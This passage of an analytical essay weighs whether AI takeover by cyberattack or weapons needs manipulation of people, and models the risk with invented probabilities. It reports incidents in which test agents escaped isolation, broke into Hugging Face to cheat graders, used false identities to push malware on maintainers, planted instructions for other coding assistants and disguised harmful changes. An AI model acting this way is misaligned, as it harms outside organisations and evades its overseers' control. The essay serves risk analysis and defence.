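Neither side should change its view much if another survey experiment finds a larger effect from a single conversation, since hardly anyone now doubts the second link. Another unsuccessful campaign chatbot shouldn't change their views much either, because a takeover aimed at a few officials wouldn't use one.

A realistic exercise with former officials would be more informative. The researchers could give them staff, rivals and a long-running AI adviser, firmly instruct them never to hand over certain powers, and have the adviser try to obtain those powers. If experienced people often gave way, and newer models succeeded more often than older ones, sceptics would have to take a persuasion-only route seriously. If the advisers failed once officials could consult a colleague or a second AI system, and newer models did no better, people who think persuasion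 alone could be enough should lower their estimates.

A field experiment could test the mass version in a similar way. Velez and colleagues' design would need a more forceful chatbot, a year of use, an outcome measure that requires participants to give something up, and a rival chatbot arguing the other side. If the first chatbot still had an effect under these conditions, that would undermine the claim that attention and opposition keep persuasion in check. If users noticed the persuasion and stopped using the chatbot before their views changed, the sceptics' case would be stronger.

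## Whether cyber and weapons takeovers need to manipulate people

On the enabler view, an AI system that took over by hacking or with a weapon would still have to get people to do things for it. Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence about hacking. In both, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. They were trying to pass the test and weren't trying to take over anything. In one incident, an agent tried hard to deceive people and failed. In the other, hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems and hardly tried to deceive anyone.

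### The maintainer who refused

The first incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

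That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. Maintainers decide which changes such a project accepts, so the agent needed one to approve its code. It researched the maintainers and pressed them for approval under several invented identities. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces parts of AISI's technical paper with more detail. The agent emailed both maintainers under false names and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to support the denial. The effort lasted about a day and a half, and the maintainer refused to accept the code.

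Even a yes would probably not have helped the agent, which seems to have chosen this project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the challenge. The agent did briefly get access to one outsider's system, but not by persuading them of anything. It got access only because that person suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment to examine it.

AISI asks people to interpret the incident with caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. Errors in some task descriptions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task, although in other runs agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI found no resulting harm. It can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings,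 or be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters.

Doubt about what the agent believed matters a lot for judging its intentions, but less for judging whether deception works, because the maintainer was real and had to decide whether to trust the agent. Still, the refusal is only weak evidence that people can resist such approaches. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

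### How agents got into Hugging Face

The second incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

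*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices.

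OpenAI's technical report describes the attack. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the public internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers, where they collected more credentials. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded private data and source code.

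| Stage | AISI's tests | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet | AISI had given the agents access | Agents exploited a software flaw |
| Getting into the target | An agent used false identities to press maintainers to accept malicious code | Agents used exposed credentials and software flaws |
| Spreading further | The agent never got this far | Agents used more flaws, and credentials they found inside |
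| Avoiding discovery | The agent denied that the code was harmful and edited its earlier activity | Agents evaded automatic checks and gave harmful files and changes innocent labels |
| End of the attack | The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped all the runs after a network alert | Many agents' runs ended together for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest |

The two cases in the table suggest that an agent is likely to target people when a person controls access. The open-source project had a human gatekeeper, so the agent tried to deceive that person. At Hugging Face, the agents could get in through software without anyone's approval. The table can't show that hacking works better than deception, because the conditions were too different. A single agent faced an alert maintainer at the open-source project, while hundreds of agents spent days probing Hugging Face, whose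 servers processed uploaded files automatically.

### Whether the agents deceived or recruited anyone

OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't mention the agents recruiting anyone or deceiving anyone into helping them. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, although they often tried to fool the automatic graders. On 19 July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, again relying on software flaws and credentials.

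Wijk and colleagues did find some borderline cases. Several agents requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few requests succeeded. One agent chose a stolen account that looked well established because approval seemed more likely. Some dataset owners review requests by hand, so an agent may have deceived an owner about who was asking. Another agent proposed a harmful change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and described it as temporary diagnostics. OpenAI describes what appears to be the same change, which set off an automatic process and never became part of the code. The false description may have helped the change escape notice, but the agent didn't need anyone to believe it.

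The clearest opportunity for social engineering came when an agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had already hacked. It considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but first asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that objected had probably taken part in the hacking. The lack of manipulation therefore depended partly on what these agents were willing to do. Agents without that scruple might have sent the email, though the attack succeeded without it.

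The investigators might have missed some deception, because they used AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and one agent failed to point out that the mislabelled change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out stronger examples. Still, any missed deception is unlikely to have been essential to the break-in, because OpenAI can explain each main stage by a flaw or a credential.

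People made the attack easier by being careless or underestimating a threat, without any agent persuading them. Users had left their credentials exposed. About two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents already using an improvised message board during an earlier ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. These agents gained time without the cover story that supporters of the enabler view often assume an AI system would need.

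### Agents that persuaded other agents

Agents used plenty of persuasion on the message board, but they directed it at each other. Some looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. One agent that hesitated received a message urging it to "please honor commit". Another still had a large budget, but agreed to end its run early after others told it to sacrifice itself for the group.

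This is not evidence that hackers need to manipulate people. Counting it as persuasion would greatly overstate how much the break-in depended on human weaknesses. Most of the agents that joined the attack also seem to have needed little pressure. They thought joining might help with their tasks, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The distinction could become harder to draw as AI systems take over jobs such as reviewing code. AISI's agent tried to influence AI systems as well as people, by hiding instructions where it thought other developers' coding assistants might follow them. If a company replaced a human reviewer with an AI one, an attacker would still have the same reason to mislead the reviewer, but training staff to be suspicious would no longer help. OpenAI's plans after the incident include training its models to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels.

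### What human attackers do

Two incidents are a small sample, but Verizon, the telecoms company, analyses a large number of real breaches every year. In its 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Misuse of credentials accounted for 13%, according to Underhill (2026) in *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

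Verizon also sorts breaches by their overall pattern. SOCRadar (2026), a security company, reports that social engineering accounted for 17% in both 2025 and 2026, while system intrusion, the largest pattern, rose from 53% to 61%. These figures describe whole breaches, so they aren't directly comparable with the 31% that began with a software flaw. The 17% probably understates how often manipulation helps an attacker, because an intrusion may start with a deceptive email, and a criminal may have stolen a password by tricking its owner. Attackers also still use manipulation, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes a shift towards phone calls and other mobile techniques that catch people off guard during the working day.

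Human attackers are an imperfect guide to what an AI system would do. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), before the latest advances in frontier models (Verizon, 2026). Few criminals can find a new flaw in well-defended software whenever they need one, but OpenAI's agents found several within weeks. An AI system might therefore rely on manipulating people even less than human hackers do. But AI also makes convincing messages easier to produce, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. If they fix enough of them, tricking employees could again become the easiest way in.

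Criminals also tend to have different aims. Most want money, and if one company is too hard to break into, they can try another. An AI system seeking power over a country would have to get into particular places, including some with no internet connection, where it might need an insider. Breach statistics also record only the methods attackers used. The substitution test depends on whether a criminal who tricked an employee could have exploited a software flaw instead, or vice versa, and no annual survey measures that.

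### RAND's four requirements for extinction

A weapons takeover seems more likely to need people, because someone has to build the weapon, move it and release it. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the strongest support for this. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

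They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, though a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

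Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to take control of whatever equipment the attack depended on, for example nuclear launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It would need the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people after society began to collapse.

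They say the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. If they are right, persuasion is necessary for extinction, which is a stronger claim than the enabler view requires.

The third requirement covers both getting help and staying hidden, and persuasion is only one way of doing either. A system could hide the production of greenhouse gases by tampering with the data that inspectors rely on. It could get a chemical plant to produce the gases by ordering and paying for them. It would have to give the staff a false account of what the gases were for, unless perhaps they had no reason to ask. Only the false account would count as persuasion under Levy and colleagues' narrower definition.

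The third and fourth requirements are also in some tension. A system that could carry on without people would need machines to maintain its power supply, repair its hardware and hunt down survivors. Once it had those machines, it would have little use for human helpers. It would need helpers mainly while acquiring the machines, unless people had already built them for their own purposes.

### Taking over without killing everyone

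The Existential Risk Observatory argued in reply that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to the three threats RAND examined.

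The reply is right that extinction and takeover are different outcomes. An AI system could take over and leave everyone alive, and a pathogen could in principle kill everyone without any AI system ruling them first. We therefore can't infer from RAND's list what a takeover requires. But the Rotterdam example makes surrender look too easy to obtain. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with an army that could occupy it, and a government might be less willing to surrender to an AI system that had a terrible weapon but no troops.

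A system trying to kill everyone has to keep its weapon secret, but one trying to make people surrender has to show them the weapon and convince them it will use it. This kind of takeover depends on communication at the decisive moment, but if the threat is real, the system doesn't need to lie, and people would be persuaded mostly by the weapon itself. Unlike in RAND's extinction scenarios, the system might also need people to keep working for it afterwards, as human occupiers do.

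The Observatory expects softer methods to help too. It suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that an AI system could use the media to shape people's beliefs so that they didn't resist, or steal money from banks and hire people to do whatever it needed. It also points out that RAND's full report distinguishes two serious dangers: deceiving the officials who can authorise a nuclear launch, and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. If either would be enough, an AI system that failed at one might still succeed through the other.

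For the pathogen scenario, RAND assumed that capable robots would have to be common. The Observatory objects that a system could hire people or convince them to do the work. A system that lacks robots can therefore use human helpers, and robots could later replace them.

### When AI replaces staff and soldiers

How long AI systems will need human helpers depends on how much work people hand over to machines. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that check. Military research could go ahead without employees who might alert the public, and strikes would be much less effective if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

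Even partial automation could have this effect. Davidson and colleagues observe that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Someone who controlled a modest number of military robots might therefore not need to win over the rest of the army. They might not need anyone's permission to control the robots either, since a system good enough at hacking could seize machines the state had already deployed.

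Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, which isn't an AI takeover. But they also consider a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that secretly have their own goals. The coup might succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves. The AI systems would not need to persuade any soldiers, because the leader would already have replaced the soldiers with AI.

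Someone still has to decide to replace the soldiers. An AI adviser might argue for it, so persuasion could matter at this stage even if it no longer mattered during the seizure of power. But Davidson and colleagues expect competition between countries to push militaries towards automation anyway, and leaders have their own reasons to want forces that never disobey. The scenario also depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields and on robots that can replace human soldiers, both well beyond what existed in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues were writing.

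### Necessity and substitution

Serious hacking doesn't require persuasion. The Hugging Face break-in succeeded without deceiving anyone, although it fell far short of a takeover. To take over by hacking, an AI system would have to keep control of many systems while their owners tried to disconnect and rebuild them, and no incident has yet tested whether an AI could do that without human help. It might also need an insider at a few isolated sites, where persuasion is much more likely to be necessary than in hacking generally.

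A weapons takeover would be hard to carry out today without people's cooperation, but it wouldn't necessarily require manipulation, since people also cooperate when they are paid, ordered or threatened. Persuasion would probably matter most in a period when AI systems can plan an attack but robots can't yet carry it out. Nobody knows how long that period will last, and it could end at different times for different jobs. Laboratory work, for instance, may be easier to automate than occupying a city.

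Substitutes for persuasion also vary in quality. A software flaw can be as useful as a deceived employee, or more so, because an employee might become suspicious or call a colleague. Money works well for routine jobs but badly for obviously criminal ones, where the helper has to be desperate, committed to the cause or unaware of what the work is for. A credible threat may work better than any argument for getting a government to surrender. An AI system that couldn't persuade anyone would therefore lose some options, and probably time, but it could still attempt many of the same attacks. Blocking persuasion would reduce the total risk by less than you might expect from how often persuasion appears in takeover scenarios.

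## What the choice does to risk estimates

Two analysts can agree on how likely each kind of takeover is and still disagree about how much of the danger depends on persuasion. The following example illustrates this with invented probabilities of takeover within a fixed period, such as twenty years. For simplicity, it leaves out honest persuasion, so its persuasion route relies on manipulation.

### Three separate routes

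Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of being able to take over through persuasion, a 3% chance through cyberattacks, and a 2% chance through weapons. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another. Adding the three figures gives 7%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two routes would both succeed. Multiplying the chances that each route fails avoids this. The chance that all three fail is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 93.16%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6.84%.

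If manipulation never worked, the persuasion route would disappear, the other two routes would stay the same, and the total would fall from 6.84% to 4.94%. Manipulation therefore accounts for 1.90 percentage points, or 28% of the risk.

### One capability behind all three

An analyst who takes the enabler view would object that the cyber and weapons figures already include attacks in which the AI system deceives an employee or recruits a helper. If manipulation never worked, many of those attacks would fail too. This analyst might give manipulation a 50% chance of working, meaning that the AI system is skilled enough at it to get much of what it needs from people. The analyst would then estimate each route twice, once assuming manipulation works and once assuming it doesn't.

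| Route | If manipulation works | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Cyber | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Weapons | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| At least one of the three | 11.99% | 1.50% | 6.74% |

The averages for the three routes match the first analyst's figures, and the total is only a tenth of a percentage point lower. But without manipulation, the total falls to 1.5%, compared with 4.94% in the first analyst's estimate. Manipulation accounts for about 5.2 percentage points, or 78% of the risk.

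The total hardly changes because two routes would rarely both succeed under either set of assumptions. Even when manipulation works, no route has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. The share changes a lot because manipulation now contributes to three routes instead of one.

Asking experts only for the probability of each route would not distinguish between these two analysts. A survey would also need a question such as how likely a cyber takeover would be if AI systems couldn't manipulate anyone.

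Manipulation's 78% share of the risk overlaps with the shares of other routes, so those can total more than 22%. If the second analyst removes the cyber route and keeps manipulation, the total risk falls from 6.74% to 3.93%, so cyberattacks account for 42% of it. The two shares add up to 120% because a takeover that needs both a deceived employee and a network intrusion counts toward both.

### How substitutes change the result

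The second analyst assumed that without manipulation, cyber risk would fall by two thirds and weapons risk by three quarters. Those assumptions produce the 78%, but they may be too strong, at least for hacking, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to deceive anyone.

The next table varies how fully the system can replace manipulation with other means. With half substitution, for example, cyber risk without manipulation is 2%, midway between 1% and 3%. The average for each route and the figures for the persuasion route stay the same throughout.

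| Substitution | Cyber risk with and without manipulation | Weapons risk with and without manipulation | Total | Total without manipulation | Share owed to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% and 1% | 3.5% and 0.5% | 6.74% | 1.50% | 78% |
| Half | 4% and 2% | 2.75% and 1.25% | 6.80% | 3.23% | 53% |
| Full | 3% and 3% | 2% and 2% | 6.84% | 4.94% | 28% |

With full substitution, the cyber and weapons routes stay at 3% and 2% whether or not manipulation works, so the combined estimate is again the first analyst's 4.94%. The AI system might still deceive people in most of its cyberattacks, but it would do just as well without deception.

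The two analysts therefore disagree mostly about how much cyber risk and weapons risk would remain without manipulation. An analyst who thinks little would remain should attribute most of the risk to manipulation, and one who thinks good substitutes exist should attribute much less, whether they call persuasion a route or an enabler.

### Leaving cases out and counting them twice

The choice of headings can also make the total wrong. Suppose a company divides the second analyst's scenarios among three teams. The cyber team considers only purely technical attacks, because it regards manipulation as another team's subject, and estimates a 1% risk. The weapons team does the same and estimates 0.5%. The persuasion team considers only takeovers by persuasion alone and estimates 2%. The total is 3.5%, about half the correct figure, because no team counted attacks that combine manipulation with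 hacking or weapons.

Another company might make the opposite mistake. Its cyber and weapons teams report their full 3% and 2%. Its persuasion team starts with the 2% for persuasion alone, then adds the takeovers that depended on manipulation from the other two routes, 2% from cyber and 1.5% from weapons, for a total of 5.5%. If the company combines the three figures as if they were independent, it gets about 10%.

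The two companies have identical beliefs about the world, yet the second reports nearly three times as much risk as the first. Regulators comparing their reports might conclude that the second company's AI system was far more dangerous.

Both companies could avoid the error by dividing the cases once, according to whether the takeover would have happened without manipulation. In the example, a risk of about 1.5% would remain without manipulation, and about 5.2% would disappear.

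In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule for attacks that share a step. They calculate the probability of the shared step directly instead of combining each attack's total as if the attacks were unrelated. They also warn against double counting that makes risk look too low. If the estimate for an early step already allows for an employee becoming suspicious, the estimate for a later step shouldn't allow for the same suspicion again, because one obstacle would then reduce the probability twice.

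Omissions are probably the harder error to notice, since the total doesn't show that a scenario is missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, where participants suggested that many current methods may produce only lower bounds because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help an analyst compare safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is safe enough to release.

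### When dependence changes the total

The total barely changed in the example because the routes were unlikely and the shared capability made each one only modestly more likely, but neither condition has to hold in other cases.

Suppose three routes to takeover each have a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.7%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 30%. A weaker correlation gives a figure in between. For example, suppose a shared cause is present half the time, and each route independently has a 50% chance when it is present and a 10% chance when it isn't. Each route still averages 30%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%.

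Dependence can matter for small probabilities too, if the shared cause is rare and powerful. Suppose manipulation has only a 10% chance of working. If it works, the persuasion, cyber and weapons routes have a 20%, 21% and 15.5% chance of success. If it doesn't, their chances are 0%, 1% and 0.5%, as before. The averages are again 2%, 3% and 2%, but the total falls to 6.0%. In the most extreme case, where the persuasion and weapons routes never succeed unless the cyber route does too, the total would be 3%.

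Dependence between routes lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, but dependence between the steps of a single route raises the chance that the route succeeds, because every step has to work. Suppose an AI system must manipulate a technician and later a minister, with a 50% chance of success each time. If the two attempts are independent, it has a 25% chance of managing both. If success depends entirely on the system's skill, and the same level of skill is enough for both people, the chance is 50%. An analyst who assumes independence everywhere would underestimate the chance that this route succeeds and overestimate how much other routes add to the total risk.

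Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Manipulation may be partly an exception, because the same skill would face different obstacles at different companies. Good security procedures could defeat a skilled manipulator at one company while another company's staff remained easy to fool.

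### Shared causes in engineering

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. An aircraft with several backup systems looks very safe if each one fails independently, but debris from a burst engine can destroy several at once. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes a software tool for safety engineers, uses this example to explain common cause analysis, the search for events that make supposedly independent faults happen together. Safety standards often require this analysis. The engineer adds the common cause to the model as an event with its own probability, links it to the faults it can trigger, and treats the remaining faults as independent. The second analyst treated manipulation much like a common cause.

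Estimating how often things fail together is difficult even for ordinary machinery. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains the alpha-factor model, which separates two quantities: how often a given component fails for any reason, and the fraction of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Engineers usually have plenty of information about the first, because they often record failures component by component, and very little about the second. Forecasters who estimate takeover risk route by route would have the same gap in their data, because they would have the last column of the second analyst's table without the two columns that produced it.

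The comparison with engine debris is imperfect because an AI system can change its approach. If deception fails, it may turn to hacking. Manipulation is also only one possible shared cause. Poor monitoring by developers and skill at planning would also help an AI system on every route. A deliberate takeover also requires a system that seeks power. If no system did, all the risk in the example would disappear, so this condition accounts for 100% of it, compared with 78% for manipulation.

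### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers use importance measures to estimate how much one part of a plant contributes to the overall risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined two of them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. Risk reduction worth is how much the risk would fall if a safety feature were perfectly reliable, which helps engineers decide what to improve. Risk achievement worth is how much the risk would rise if the feature had failed, which helps them decide what they must maintain. The commission's glossary of risk terms lists both, along with the Fussell-Vesely and Birnbaum measures.

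In the takeover example, the nearest thing to a safety feature is people's resistance to manipulation. Manipulation would never work if that resistance were perfectly reliable and would always work if it had failed. The table compares the two analysts' assumptions. For the comparison, the first analyst's persuasion route also has a 4% chance if manipulation works and none if it doesn't.

| Measure | Meaning in the example | Manipulation affects one route | Manipulation affects all three |
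|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction worth | Present risk divided by the risk if manipulation never worked | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Risk achievement worth | Risk if manipulation always worked, divided by present risk | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Fussell-Vesely | Share of the risk that would disappear if manipulation never worked | 28% | 78% |
| Birnbaum | Difference in risk between manipulation always working and never working | 3.8 points | 10.5 points |

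All four measures are higher when manipulation affects every route, but they have different uses. Risk reduction worth measures the effect of a perfect defence. Risk achievement worth is more relevant to someone who worries about future models, because it measures the effect of AI systems becoming so good at manipulation that it always works. In the second analyst's model, the total would then rise from 6.74% to 12%. That is a smaller proportional change than a perfect defence would bring, because manipulation already works half the time.

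The Birnbaum measure shows how much a disagreement about manipulation affects the total risk estimate. Suppose one expert thinks manipulation has a 20% chance of working and another thinks 80%. Their total risk estimates are 5.7% and 8.0% if manipulation affects only the persuasion route, but 3.6% and 9.9% if it affects all three routes and nothing can substitute for it. Levy and colleagues found such disagreement in their FAR.AI survey of eight experts. On the enabler view, better measurements of persuasion would also improve estimates for the cyber and weapons routes.

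These measures are only as accurate as the model behind them. A nuclear engineer can usually check a pump's failure rate against records from many plants. Nobody has comparable records for takeovers, so an importance figure of 78% describes an analyst's beliefs and is not a measurement.

### How published AI risk models handle shared capabilities

No published model examined here gives a probability for a whole takeover under both views of persuasion, though some include tools that such a calculation would need.

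Murray and colleagues calculate risk from how often somebody attempts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much harm it does. They represent the steps as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. If several steps depend on the same thing, such as an attacker's skill, the analyst can add it as a common parent, with an arrow to each step. An AI system's skill at manipulation could be a common parent in a model of takeover.

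Their method can also represent substitutes. The analyst joins steps with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities if an attacker needs all of them, but uses an OR gate if any one of several methods is enough. In Murray and colleagues' example of an OR gate, an attacker can get into a company's systems by social engineering or by exploiting a software flaw. If social engineering had a 50% chance of working and the flaw a 60% chance, to use invented figures, an attacker who could independently try both would get in 80% of the time. Removing social engineering would lower that to 60%, so losing a method that works half the time would reduce the attacker's chances by only a quarter.

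A third kind of gate, called CHOICE, covers cases in which trying one method rules out another, perhaps because the attempt would expose the attacker. This may suit manipulation better than an OR gate does. If an AI system tries to deceive a security officer and fails, its developers may shut it down before it can look for a software flaw. An analyst who used an OR gate for this case would overestimate how much a second method helps the attacker.

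Murray and colleagues' method has gaps that matter here. It has no term for causes of success that nobody has thought of, a simplification they acknowledge. It also doesn't model the likely link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it. They intend the method to cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The method normally starts from the level of risk without AI, and loss of control has no such baseline.

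The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack by human criminals and states. It divides each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine. AI seemed to help most with three tactics, initial access, execution and impact. ATT&CK lists methods of manipulating people under all three, but it also lists purely technical methods, so the result doesn't show that manipulation was responsible. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They also criticise the usual practice of testing each capability in isolation, because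 it misses how capabilities interact.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) deals with shared capabilities more directly. In its "bottleneck analysis", an assessor imagines one feature of an AI system at the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else constant and asks what new harms become possible. Applied to manipulation, this is close to risk achievement worth expressed in words rather than numbers. The assessor can then examine pairs of features to find dangers that neither would create alone.

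Wisakanto and colleagues make their categories overlap on purpose, so that scenarios are less likely to fall between them. For example, they take phishing from ATT&CK's list of hacking methods and file an AI version under knowledge of psychology. The overlap would cause double counting if the assessor added up the scenarios' risks, but they report the highest risk level among the scenarios instead. This keeps the worst danger visible, but it can hide a capability that adds a little risk to many scenarios without being responsible for the worst one. Their likelihood bands are also wide. Each of the higher bands covers roughly a factor of ten, so a fall from 6.74% to 1.5% might not show up.

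A more complete model isn't necessarily better, because someone has to estimate each link it includes, usually with little data. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten possible pairwise links and ten have forty-five. Touzet and colleagues list copulas, formulas for how strongly events tend to occur together, as an option for modelling dependence. Murray and colleagues suggest them for cases where the analyst can't identify the common cause, but left them out of their own cyber models for simplicity. For persuasion, the likely cause is known, so a single common parent with two estimates for each route is probably enough to start with.

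Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models and comparing them. They argue that if two models give very different amounts of risk but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, the agreement on ranking may matter more for decisions. In the invented example, the two analysts' totals differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but their rankings differ. In the first analysis, eliminating cyberattacks would reduce the risk more than eliminating manipulation would (2.9 percentage points against 1.9). In the second, eliminating manipulation would reduce it more (5.2 against 2.8). Anyone who compared only the totals would miss this disagreement, which could change how they spend their money.

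## What the choice does to defence priorities

Suppose a government can afford to halve either the risk of a cyber takeover or the risk of a takeover by persuasion, but not both. In the first analyst's model, where the three routes are separate, halving cyber risk from 3% to 1.5% lowers the total risk by 1.44 percentage points, while halving persuasion risk from 2% to 1% lowers it by 0.95 points. Cyber defence comes first because cyber is the largest of the three risks.

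In the second analyst's model, manipulation helps on every route. Halving its chance of working, from 50% to 25%, lowers the total from 6.74% to 4.12%, a drop of 2.62 percentage points. Halving cyber risk lowers the total by only 1.41 points, so on this model defence against manipulation comes first. The government's choice therefore depends on which analyst's model it accepts.

### When cyber defence comes first again

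The second analyst's order of priorities holds only if an AI system would struggle to replace manipulation with another method. The table uses the same three levels of substitution as before.

| Substitution | Saved by halving the chance that manipulation works | Saved by halving cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 points | 1.41 points |
| Half | 1.79 points | 1.43 points |
| Full | 0.95 points | 1.44 points |

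The two programmes save about the same when the system can replace roughly 70% of what manipulation gives it. Above that level, cyber defence comes first again.

Cost can also reverse the order of priority. Without substitution, the programme against manipulation could cost up to about 1.9 times as much as the cyber programme and still reduce risk more for the money. With half substitution, the limit is about 1.25 times. In the first analyst's model, the programme against manipulation would have to cost less than two thirds as much as the cyber programme to reduce risk more for the money.

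The saving of 2.62 points also assumes a programme that makes manipulation less likely to work everywhere, and few real defences do that. A programme that protected only the public and its leaders might halve the risk from the persuasion route but leave the other two routes unchanged. In the second analyst's model that would save 0.92 points, less than cyber defence would. A programme that protected only the staff of companies and laboratories, halving the chance that manipulation helps with cyberattacks and weapons, would save 1.64 points. So a government that accepted the enabler view would expect a larger saving from protecting these staff than from teaching voters to recognise propaganda.

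### What each position implies

The four positions on persuasion tend to lead to different arrangements inside a company or government, but an organisation can still borrow a test or a defence from another row.

| Position | Who owns the problem | What they test | What triggers safeguards | Which defences follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own route | A manipulation team | Whether a model can change beliefs and behaviour on important subjects | A threshold for manipulation | Disclosure, detection of influence campaigns, protection for leaders |
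| Enabler | The cyber and weapons teams, or whoever runs each vulnerable step | Whether a model can get a particular person to do a particular thing | The threshold for each route, with persuasive skill as one input | Identity checks, two-person approval, limits on agents' outreach |
| Both | A manipulation team and the route teams, with someone to compare their scenarios | Both of the above | Either kind of threshold | Both sets, at a higher cost |
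| Neither | Nobody by name, so in practice the people who monitor models | Whether a model deceives its users or exceeds its permissions | Signs of misuse or misbehaviour | Monitoring, isolation, rules on use |

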